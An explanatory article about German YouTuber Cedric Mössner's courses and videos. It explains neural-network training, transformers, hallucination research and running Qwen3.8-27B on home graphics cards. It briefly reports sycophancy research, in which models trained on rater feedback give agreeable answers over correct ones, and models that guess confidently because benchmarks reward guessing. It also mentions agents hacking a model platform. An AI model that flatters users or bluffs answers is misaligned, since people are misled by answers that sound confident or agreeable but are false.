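# Cedric Mössner's German-language explainers on how large language models work

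## Cedric Mössner, his channel and his courses on neural networks

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist and YouTuber who explains programming, IT security and artificial intelligence to a German-speaking audience under the name "The Morpheus". His subjects include neural networks and language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. His videos are free. He also offers longer programming courses, most of them paid, on Udemy, an online marketplace for video lessons.

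According to BTC-ECHO's undated biography *Cedric Mössner*, he studied computer science in Karlsruhe, focusing on cryptography, IT security and machine learning, and has taught online since 2012. He therefore studied machine learning well before chatbots made it a popular topic. BTC-ECHO covers cryptocurrencies, and its biography emphasizes why Mössner likes them. He sees them as a way to regain some of the anonymity that people lose to surveillance.

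On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, The Morpheus has the motto "Komplizierte IT einfach erklärt - seit 2012!" (complicated IT explained simply, since 2012) and offers news on tech, cybersecurity and AI. The account had about 3,480 followers and 1,220 posts in August 2026, though the follower count doesn't measure his YouTube audience. Some of his YouTube viewers can certainly program. In 2018, for example, Matthias Schwarz published a small Java library, listed on GitLab under *TheMorpheus407*, for connecting to a coding challenge run by "the german youtuber" of that name.

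Mössner's videos also appear on a server named after his channel, which runs PeerTube, free software for hosting your own video site. Christian Spaan, who runs the German-language blog s3nnet, regularly embeds the videos in posts that preserve their descriptions and sometimes their chapter lists.

One of those lists shows fairly well how Mössner builds an explanation, although its subject is security. The video in s3nnet's *Warum will Windows eigentlich TPMs?* (September 2026) is about the TPM, a small cryptographic component that Windows 11 requires. It starts with the annoyance of owning a computer that still works but no longer qualifies for the new Windows. The definition comes at 1:42 and takes about a minute. Next come the example of a stolen laptop and two minutes of advertising for a backup service. From 6:15 to 21:02, nearly all the chapters explain mechanisms: how Windows' disk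 encryption protects its keys, which software may start, how the TPM records what did start, and when it releases the key.

One chapter covers the order of the recorded measurements, a detail many popular accounts would leave out. The order matters because a TPM hashes each new measurement together with the previous value, so loading the same programs in a different order produces a different result. Mössner discusses where the protection ends, who profits from the requirement and who gets to make decisions about one's own computer only after this. The last question fits the concern with surveillance in the BTC-ECHO biography.

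AI is also a regular subject of his videos. In September 2026, Spaan's *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* covered AI agents breaking into a model-sharing platform, and Spaan's *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* covered a language model for home graphics cards. In November, s3nnet's *Was hat es mit dem KI-Bias wirklich auf sich?* covered biased AI advice, and in December, s3nnet's *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* covered computer-checked proofs. The assessment of his accuracy rests mainly on video descriptions, chapter lists and catalogue entries for his courses, which show what he covered more often than what he said about it.

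### The courses

Comidoc, a site that tracks Udemy courses, listed 37 active courses on its page *Cedric Mössner* in April 2025, with 306 hours of material, 31,024 students and an average rating of 4.09 from 3,192 reviews. These are Comidoc's figures, not Udemy's, and the student total may count a person once for each course they took. The first course dates from June 2017 and the latest material from February 2023.

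Most of the catalogue is ordinary programming and security. The longest course takes beginners through Python in 37 hours. The most popular paid one, with 2,800 students, teaches people to hack websites and web applications. There are also 17 hours on theoretical cryptography and eight on formal logic, so Mössner doesn't avoid theory. Four courses deal with data analysis or neural networks:

| Course | Length | Last update | Students (Comidoc, April 2025) |
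|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Studio (free) | 3.5 hours | August 2019 | 3,300 |
| PyTorch | 6.5 hours | January 2018 | 490 |
| Data Science mit Python | 10 hours | August 2021 | 67 |
| Tensorflow für Python Programmierer | 8.5 hours | February 2021 | 66 |

"Tensorflow für Python Programmierer" is the course in which Mössner most directly teaches neural networks to programmers. TensorFlow is Google's software library for building and training them. The title indicates the main prerequisite, which is knowing Python. Comidoc lists no syllabus or projects for the course. The title of the course on PyTorch, a rival library, is more informative, adding "6 Neuronale Netze einfach in Python erstellen" (create six neural networks easily in Python). That course lasts six and a half hours, which leaves little more than an hour for each network, including any theory, so it seems to focus on getting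 the networks to run.

The data science course fits in before either of these. Its title names three Python libraries: NumPy for calculating with large blocks of numbers, Pandas for tables, and Plotly for charts. A beginner who took the Python course, then data science, then TensorFlow would watch 55.5 hours of video. The subjects build on one another, though Mössner may not have planned the courses as a sequence.

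*Deep Learning Studio* is a free course for people with less time. Its catalogue entry calls it a gentle introduction, in which learners drag the layers of a network into place with the mouse. They don't need to program the network itself, and Mössner shows them the little Python often needed to prepare the data.

By Comidoc's count, the free course has fifty times as many students as the TensorFlow course, but many of them probably never got far. Signing up costs nothing, and the *Deep Learning Studio* entry shows 41 ratings beside a figure of 2,770, apparently its enrolments at an earlier date. That is about 1.5 ratings per hundred students, against roughly ten per hundred across Mössner's whole catalogue. The three paid courses together account for about 2% of his students. His detailed teaching on neural networks has reached a few hundred people on Udemy, and any wider influence he has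 on how German speakers understand AI must come from the videos.

The courses are also old. Mössner last updated the PyTorch one in January 2018, three months before PyTorch 0.4 changed how programmers handle the library's basic data type. Since 2024, TensorFlow has installed a new major version of Keras, the part of the library that most people use to define their networks. A learner who copies code from 2021 will probably have to repair some of it, though the underlying mathematics has not changed.

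### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the adjustable numbers in those calculations, which are called parameters or weights. The German course slides *Deep Learning Modell* define a model as an architecture together with a set of parameters. The programmer chooses the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect.

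The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (usually with one more adjustable constant) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice of activation function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Without this step, there would be no point in stacking layers. If one layer multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, the pair multiplies by 6, which a single layer could do. The kink at zero lets a stack of layers represent something other than a straight line.

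Universität des Saarlandes' *Neuronale Netze* (2026) follows a picture of a digit through such a network. The pixel values go in, each layer passes its results to the next, and the output neuron with the largest activation gives the answer, in this case 8. Even a very small network has too many parameters to choose by hand. With a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and no layers between input and output, each of the ten output neurons needs 784 weights and a constant, for a total of 7,850 parameters.

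Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers and improves them step by step. A single neuron with one input, one weight and no activation function is enough to show one step. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the output is off by 2. Squaring that difference gives the squared error, 4, a common measure of how wrong a network is.

Should the weight go up or down, and by how much? For this example the squared error is (2w − 3)², where w is the weight. The gradient is the slope of that expression: how fast the error changes as the weight changes. Here it equals 4 × (2w − 3), which at w = 0.5 comes to −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight gives a smaller error. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight against the gradient, by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

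- new weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3
- new output: 1.3 × 2 = 2.6
- new squared error: (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16

One step has cut the error from 4 to 0.16. The slope is now much gentler, at −1.6, and a second step takes the weight to 1.46, the output to 2.92 and the error to 0.0064. The perfect weight is 1.5, and the steps get smaller as the weight approaches it.

The programmer chooses the learning rate, and a bad choice makes training fail. At 0.25, the first step takes the weight to 2.5 and the output to 5, as far above the target as it had been below. The next step takes the weight back to 0.5, and it alternates between these two values forever. At 0.3, the error rises from 4 to 7.84 on the first step and keeps growing.

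Real training also has to fit many examples at once. Suppose a second example pairs the input 1 with the right answer 1. A weight of 1.5 fits the first example and a weight of 1 fits the second, so no single weight fits both. The total squared error is lowest at a weight of 1.4, where the outputs are 2.8 and 1.4. More neurons would allow a closer fit, but the weights of a trained network are still usually a compromise across its examples rather than a store of correct answers.

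In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates how much the error changes with that weight. If a second neuron with weight 1 follows the first one, the output is still 1 and the target is still 3, so the error changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 for each unit of output. The gradient for the second weight is −4 times that neuron's input of 1, which gives −4. The gradient for the first weight is −4 times the second neuron's weight of 1, times the original input of 2, which gives −8. A network with a hundred layers uses the same method with more multiplications. One pass from back to front gives the gradient for every weight.

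*Python*, a set of 2020 seminar slides from Universität Hamburg, summarizes all this by stating that supervised learning, which is learning from examples with known answers, recalculates the weights by backpropagation. That is fine as a summary, but it merges two steps. Backpropagation finds the gradients, and gradient descent then uses them to change the weights. The distinction matters because programmers often replace gradient descent with a more refined rule but keep backpropagation. Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, also learn this way, with billions of weights.

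A large network can achieve a low error on its training examples partly by memorising them, so developers test it on examples they held back. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, and the Saarland slides list precision and recall among the alternatives. Accuracy can mislead badly. If one digit in ten is an 8, a program that always answers "not an 8" is 90% accurate, but its recall, the share of actual 8s it finds, is zero.

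Mössner's courses require less of this than one might think, because TensorFlow and PyTorch work out the gradients automatically. The programmer writes the calculation from input to error, and the library does the backward pass, so it is possible to train a working network without calculating a slope. Deep Learning Studio removes most of the remaining code as well. This makes the subject much more accessible, but when training fails, a learner who has never seen the sum above has no particular reason to suspect the learning rate.

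Mössner's course description includes one technical caveat, that data often needs some preparation in Python even when the network needs no code. The single neuron shows why this is correct. If its input were 2,000 instead of 2, perhaps because someone recorded a length in millimetres instead of metres, and everything else stayed the same, the output would be 1,000 and the gradient 3,988,000. One step at the same learning rate would then move the weight from 0.5 to about −399,000. Dividing the input by 1,000 beforehand would prevent this and takes one line of Python, whereas dragging the layers into a different order would not help.

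## How a transformer turns text into an answer, and how Mössner explains it

The transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, is a stack of layers that combine attention with further calculation. Attention updates the representation of each token (a word, part of a word or character) with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. No known Mössner video is devoted to transformers or ChatGPT, and none of the 32 course titles shown on Comidoc mentions either. It is therefore unclear how he explains them, whether he uses the common summary that a model "only predicts the next word", or what he says about invented answers.

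Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built it for translation, and it beat the best earlier systems at turning English into German.

### From a German sentence to the next token

Januschewsky (2026), in *Wie ein Sprachmodell das nächste Wort findet*, gave a language model the unfinished sentence "Ein Sprachmodell sagt immer das nächste" (a language model always says the next) and looked at what happened inside the model. It was a 24-layer version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Only the smallest Qwen2.5, with about half a billion parameters, has exactly 24 layers.

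Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies usually have tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries (0xkato, 2026, *How LLMs Actually Work*). "Ein" is common enough to be a single token, while "Sprachmodell" probably becomes two or more, perhaps "Sprach" and "modell".

These numbers are only labels, so the model looks up a vector for each one. In this model, each vector is a list of 896 numbers learned during training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

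The model also needs the word order. Without it, a single attention step would give "Anna" the same result in "Peter liebt Anna" and "liebt Peter Anna". The 2017 transformer added a pattern of numbers for each position to the vectors. Qwen2.5 instead takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each one by an angle that depends on its position, so the distance between two tokens affects how well they match.

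For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Färber, in *SecretLLM*, a lecture given in Dresden, compares this to a YouTube search, where the query is the text in the search bar, the keys are titles and descriptions, and the values are the videos. The comparison is helpful up to the last step. YouTube returns separate videos, whereas attention blends all the values into one vector. The formula is:

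softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

- Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.
- Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. QKᵀ then contains a score for every query with every key, which comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.
- d is the length of each query and key.
- softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

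Suppose a token's scaled scores for two other tokens are 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives weights of 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or about 0.88 and 0.12. If the two tokens' values are 10 and 0, the weighted sum is about 8.8.

Without the division by √d, the scores would have been 16 and 0, since d is 64 in this Qwen model, and the second token would have received about a ten-millionth of the weight. *Transformer verstehen* (2026), a German tutorial, explains that the scores are scaled because large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token.

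The tutorial's example, however, doesn't match how a chatbot works. In it, "Katze" (cat) draws most strongly on "Matte" (mat), which comes later in the sentence. A GPT-style model hides later tokens because, as the slides *Lecture Transformer Architecture* (2026) explain, it could otherwise look at the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

Each layer runs several such attention calculations in parallel, 14 in this model, and adds the results to the token's vector. An ordinary neural network then processes each vector separately. According to 0xkato, this network holds a large share of what the model has stored. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every entry in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, including 34.2% for "Wort" (word).

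Separate software then chooses a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. With a random draw, Januschewsky's model would write something other than "Wort" about two times in three. *Transformer Explainer*, an interactive page that runs the older model GPT-2, has controls for this draw. A temperature of 0.8 divides the scores by 0.8 before the softmax, which would turn weights of 0.88 and 0.12 into 0.92 and 0.08. A "top-k" of 5 discards all but the five most likely tokens. The chosen token joins the text, and the model calculates the next one.

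### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Wort" and the model gave it a probability of 34.2%, the error is 1.07. At 90%, it would be 0.11. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. Every position in every sentence provides a training example that nobody has to label, which is why developers can use so much text.

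The model learns most of its vocabulary, grammar and factual knowledge this way, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. It continues documents, so if someone types in an exam question, it may well write the next question instead of answering.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), usually called the InstructGPT paper. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This is called instruction fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now learns from the kind of answers users want.

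Training from human feedback came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. The scores convert to probabilities in the same way as in the attention example, so if two answers score 2 and 0, the estimated chance that a person prefers the first is 88%. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

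The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had surely learned less, but it was better at doing what people asked, so these later stages seem to have mainly changed how the model used what it had already learned.

They also train a model to give answers its raters like, which are not always correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people and reward models sometimes rate a well-written answer that agrees with the user above a correct one.

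Since 2024, developers have added reasoning training, which relies much less on raters' preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a particularly clear example. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions, and rewarded it for answering correctly and keeping to a simple format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

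During this training the model learned to write out long working before it answered. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so its main way of doing more computation on a problem is to write more tokens. Attention can also use each line of working when the model generates later tokens. Reasoning training can therefore change which problems a model can solve in practice, as well as the style of its answers.

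In the description of his video on AI bias, which s3nnet preserves, Mössner does ask whether AI is simply as prejudiced as the internet it learned from. That could be true straight after pretraining, but a company then chooses the sample answers, the raters and the rewards, and each choice can reduce a prejudice or add one. In the video's last chapter, "Wo der Bias entsteht" (where the bias arises), Mössner addresses the right problem, whichever of these stages he discusses.

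### Does a model "only predict the next word"?

The summary describes the model's output almost correctly. The random draw explains why the same question can get different answers, and because each chosen token joins the text, a chatbot that has begun a sentence badly tends to carry on from there. The correct term is "token" rather than "word", and the difference explains some odd failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The model receives a few numbered chunks instead of letters, so it can count the Ds only if it has learned how each chunk is spelled. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the letters out one at a time and got the correct answer, 1.

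"Predicts" is accurate for pretraining, when the model's probabilities are forecasts of how a real text continues. After training from feedback or on checkable problems, there is no existing text to match, and a high probability means something closer to "answers with this token here tended to earn a reward".

The most misleading word is "only", because it suggests that the calculation must be shallow. A program that has to predict what follows "37 × 43 =" in a text it has never encountered could guess from similar sums, but the reliable way is to work out 1591. The training target doesn't determine which method the model learns, so one has to look inside the model to find out.

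Januschewsky looked inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the vectors after each layer to see which token they would produce at that point. The probability of "Wort" stayed near zero for 22 of the 24 layers and rose only at the end. Januschewsky concludes that a language model doesn't know what it is going to say until it has finished calculating.

I expect the measurement to hold up better than the conclusion. The logit lens reads early layers as though they used the same format as the last one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues trained a small converter for each layer and got better predictions from the early layers than the logit lens gives. So the model could have begun to represent "Wort" earlier, in a form that Januschewsky's method doesn't detect.

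There is also direct evidence of planning beyond the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. Before the model began that line, they found internal activity representing "rabbit", the word the line would end on. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose the earlier words partly to reach a word several tokens away.

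A better short version for programmers would be "it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one". It is hardly longer, and it leaves open how much goes into the calculation.

### Why language models make things up

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

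Their explanation has two parts, and the first is about pretraining. A model can get grammar and spelling right in sentences that weren't in its training text because both follow patterns. No pattern can give it a stranger's birthday, so it has to guess if the date wasn't in its training text, and the guessed date looks the same as a correct one.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly realistic and that it gives an answer.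 A program that looked up known answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

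They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

OpenAI's post about the paper compares two models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

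This account works only if models have some usable measure of their own certainty, and there is decent evidence that they do. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right. The match was much worse after the later training stages, but such training can also reduce invented information. In the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 invented information in 41% of its answers on tasks meant to be answered from a supplied text, compared with 21% for InstructGPT.

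Checking the probability of each token, which many models make available, is an unreliable way for programmers to catch hallucinations. In Januschewsky's sentence, "Wort" had a probability of only 34%, partly because "Token" would also have been a good ending. A model can also give a high probability to a false date if the same mistake is common in its training text.

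## Running a language model on a home graphics card

In late August 2026, Mössner published a video about Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. In the video's description, Mössner asks whether it really changes how we can use AI, "Oder doch noch nicht so ganz?" (or not quite yet?). The description doesn't include his verdict or results, nor does it name his graphics card, his settings or the tasks he tried. Other people have tested the same model, and their measurements answer much of his question.

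### What it takes to run the model

IUNO's *Lokale KI How To* (2026), a guide from the Berlin university HTW, describes a desktop program such as LM Studio as the easiest way to start. The user can search for a model, load it and chat with it without using a command line. Ollama does the same for people who prefer to type commands. Either program downloads the model's parameters, copies them into the graphics card's memory and calculates one token after another. After the download, the model needs no internet connection and the user's text stays on the computer.

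Graphics memory is the main obstacle. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB to store them. Few home graphics cards have more than 24 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 27 billion parameters need 13.5 GB.

Real files are larger than this. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that publishes quantized models, lists the total memory to plan for:

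| Bits per parameter | Parameters alone | Memory needed (Unsloth) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 16–19 GB |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 9–11 GB |
| 1 | 3.4 GB | 7–8 GB |

The difference in the first row is mostly due to rounding. *Deploying Qwen3.8-27B* (alokrm, 2026) gives the model's size as 27.78 billion parameters, which take 55.6 GB at two bytes each. The lower rows differ because a quantized file also has to store scaling factors and usually keeps the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. A "1-bit" model therefore uses well over one bit per parameter on average.

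The conversation so far takes up memory too, because the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens instead of recalculating them for each new one. Qwen's model card, the technical description that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the parameters, gives enough detail to work out the cost. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. Each of the 16 stores four keys and four values per token, and each key or value is a list of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number:

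16 × (4 + 4) × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

A conversation of 32,000 tokens then needs about 2.1 GB. The longest one the model supports without special settings, 262,144 tokens, needs about 17 GB, which is more than the 4-bit parameters take up. The other 48 layers use a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the text. If all 64 layers used ordinary attention, both conversations would need four times as much memory.

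A 24 GB card holding a 17 GB model has room for at most about 100,000 tokens, and somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs memory. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly concludes that 24 GB works, 32 GB is comfortable and 48 GB removes most of the compromises. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, is enough to get started.

Quantization also makes the model faster. For each new token, the card reads nearly all the parameters from its memory. Popular AI lists a workstation card that reads 1,344 GB per second. At 16 bits, it could read the model's 54 GB of parameters about 25 times a second, which limits it to about 25 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the limit is about 100. The model can exceed these limits by drafting several tokens and checking them together, but many setups fall well short of the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX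 5090 and beyond* found that plenty of graphics memory doesn't make up for slow software.

### What quantization costs in quality

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program that quantizes a model has to round. It usually divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group a scaling factor. If the factor is 0.1, the available values are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.2, and one of −0.68 becomes −0.7. A neuron adds up thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

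The measured quality loss at around 4 bits per parameter is small. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports that a version with 3.84 bits per parameter kept 99.63% of the 16-bit model's quality, and a smaller one kept 98.72%. ByteShape makes these versions and tested them itself, so the figures are probably on the favourable side.

An average like that can also understate the loss on long tasks. Suppose quantization raises the chance of a serious mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. Nobody would notice the difference on a single question, but the chance of completing a 100-step task without such a mistake falls from 90% to 82%.

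Below about 3 bits, the result depends heavily on the method of compression. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) tried a 1-bit version on a Mac Studio and called the result "brain damage". Three weeks later, the company Prism ML released Bonsai 2, which cuts the same model to 5.9 GB by allowing each parameter only three values (minus one, zero or plus one), multiplied by a factor shared by 128 parameters. With a factor of 0.4, the parameter of 0.23 would become 0.4 and the one of −0.68 would become −0.4. Despite this very coarse rounding, Prism ML promises 98.2% of the original performance. KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026) notes that early tests cast doubt on this claim and that the model needs a modified version of the usual software. A successor of just under 6 GB was available by the end of November, and Langner's *Ternary Bonsai 2.5* (2026) presents it as a model for gaming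 cards.

I would treat 4 bits as the safe choice for now and anything near 2 bits as an experiment. (The smaller versions are cheap to try, since they cost nothing but a download.)

### Is it as good as Claude Opus?

Mössner's video has had two titles, and both compare the model with Claude Opus, a series of large models that Anthropic runs on its own servers. *So gut wie Opus 5 (low) für meine eigene Grafikkarte?* (As good as Opus 5 (low) for my own graphics card?; Spaan, 2026) embedded the video from YouTube on 27 August. The "(low)" presumably means Opus 5 with its reasoning effort set to low. On 2 September, Spaan embedded a video with the same description from Mössner's PeerTube server, now titled "Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!" (Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!).

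The evidence doesn't establish that Mössner corrected himself. YouTube and PeerTube store titles separately, so he may have used a different one on each from the start. He doesn't explain the difference in either description. The second listing may reflect Spaan's preferences, because s3nnet's *Rundschau* post from 1 September recommends PeerTube as a way to avoid Google's data collection.

The Opus 4.6 title is easier to support. Qwen's model card compares the model with Opus 4.6 at maximum effort and doesn't include Opus 5 at all. The comparison was also in circulation before Mössner's video: AInauten News' *Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B Rivals Opus 4.6 for Free Locally* (2026) appeared on 17 August. These are some of the scores on the card:

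| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| CoWorkBench (office work, Qwen's own test) | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Outside Alibaba's two in-house tests, Qwen3.8-27B beats Opus 4.6 in three of the seven text comparisons and loses four. It also wins every comparison involving images or operating a screen. A user on the model's discussion page was therefore wrong to object that it beats Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own tests.

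However, some of the wins are less reliable than they look. For SWE-bench Pro, the Qwen team ran its own models on a version of the test with faulty tasks corrected but used the officially published score for Opus, so the 8-point lead is based on two different setups. The improvement over Alibaba's previous model of the same size is more convincing because the team tested both models in the same way. The score rose from 53.5 to 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro and from 13.3 to 42.2 on DeepSWE, another programming test.

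The AI hosting company Qubrid reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models, gave Qwen3.8-27B 52 points on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort. The score supports the view that the model is very strong for its size. But it is weak evidence of how the model would compare with Opus on a particular job, and it doesn't measure how the model runs on a home graphics card.

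### Why similar scores can mean different usefulness

The high scores depend on a lot of reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B uses its highest effort setting by default, and another user on the discussion page complained that this makes the scores look good while the table leaves out time and tokens. Someone pointed out in reply that Opus 4.6 was also at maximum effort, so the comparison was fair. I think both are right, because the comparison of answers is reasonable but a home user has to wait while the model reasons. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers and the card generates 30 tokens per second, the answer takes about five and a half minutes to begin.

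According to the model card, lowering the reasoning effort can make tasks with many steps take longer overall, because the model may make more failed attempts. By default, the model also keeps its reasoning from earlier messages, which fills the memory set aside for the conversation.

The scores presumably also come from the 16-bit model, which needs 56 GB. Someone with a 24 GB card runs a compressed version, often with a shorter conversation limit, and may not get the same results.

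The nine-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is what one would expect if a small model stores fewer rare facts, and a model tends to make things up where it lacks facts. Someone who asks about an obscure historical event will probably notice this, while a programmer who supplies the relevant files may hardly notice it.

Two models with identical scores can still differ in what they can do. If each solves 60 of 100 tasks, they might have only 20 solved tasks in common. Each would then solve 40 tasks that the other fails, and a user whose work resembles one of those groups of 40 could find the model that solves them much better.

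Qwen3.8-27B may well change how we can use AI for routine work. TerminalBytes ran it for ten days on a Mac Studio, using it to summarize news feeds and to rename and file scanned documents, and called it the first local model trustworthy enough to do such chores unsupervised. It is less reliable at difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of demanding multi-step tasks, it succeeded on the first attempt only 20.4% of the time, though that is almost twice its predecessor's rate.

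### What c't 3003 recommends

c't 3003, the video channel of the German computer magazine *c't*, gives more specific advice. In the description of heise online's *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe*, a video from about the same week as Mössner's, the channel recommends Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a 4-bit version for people with 16 GB of fast graphics memory. It also names a program to use it with, the coding assistant OpenCode.

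This advice makes sense even though 35 billion parameters at 4 bits need at least 17.5 GB, because only 3 billion of them are active for any one token, as "A3B" in the name indicates. Schock (2026), in *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, describes the design in a newer model of the same size, which contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses nine of them per token. The computer reads roughly 1.5 GB per token, compared with 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its parameters every time. It can therefore keep some of the experts in slower ordinary memory and still answer at a decent speed, whereas Qwen3.8-27B slows down much more when part of it doesn't fit on the card.

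In November the channel also recommended Qwen3.8-27B in the description of heise online's *Lokale KI*, linking to Unsloth's download. The chapter list in Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Lokale KI*, shows two minutes on memory and quantization, then seven on test machines and measurements. Other chapters cover installing the software and the differences between Linux, Windows and macOS.

Mössner and c't 3003 therefore both considered the 27B model worth their viewers' time. c't 3003 matches a model to the amount of memory a viewer has, whereas Mössner's titles and description offer a comparison with Opus but no hardware advice, though he may well give some in the video. For someone deciding what to download, the c't 3003 descriptions are more useful.

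This kind of advice goes out of date quickly. On 4 December, Schock reported that the new Qwen4-35B-A3B had scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and every other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its scale since August, so this score isn't comparable with the earlier 52. The new model has the same total and active parameter counts as the one c't 3003 suggested for 16 GB cards in August, so people who followed that advice can probably switch without buying new hardware.

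## What Mössner says about trusting AI results

People can judge a local model by giving it work they know how to check, but they can't do this with a mathematical proof that very few people can follow. Mössner discussed such proofs in two videos from November and December 2026, asking who checks them, who does the work and whether people still understand the results they use.

### The hypothesis that an AI refuted

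s3nnet's *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!* (OpenAI turns computer science research upside down?!) embedded the first video on 9 November. It spends fifteen and a half minutes on "ETH" before it reaches the refutation. Many German speakers know ETH as a university in Zurich, but here it must be the exponential time hypothesis. Mössner's description mentions a basic assumption of computer science that OpenAI's AI has refuted, and two weeks earlier OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had announced that this hypothesis is false.

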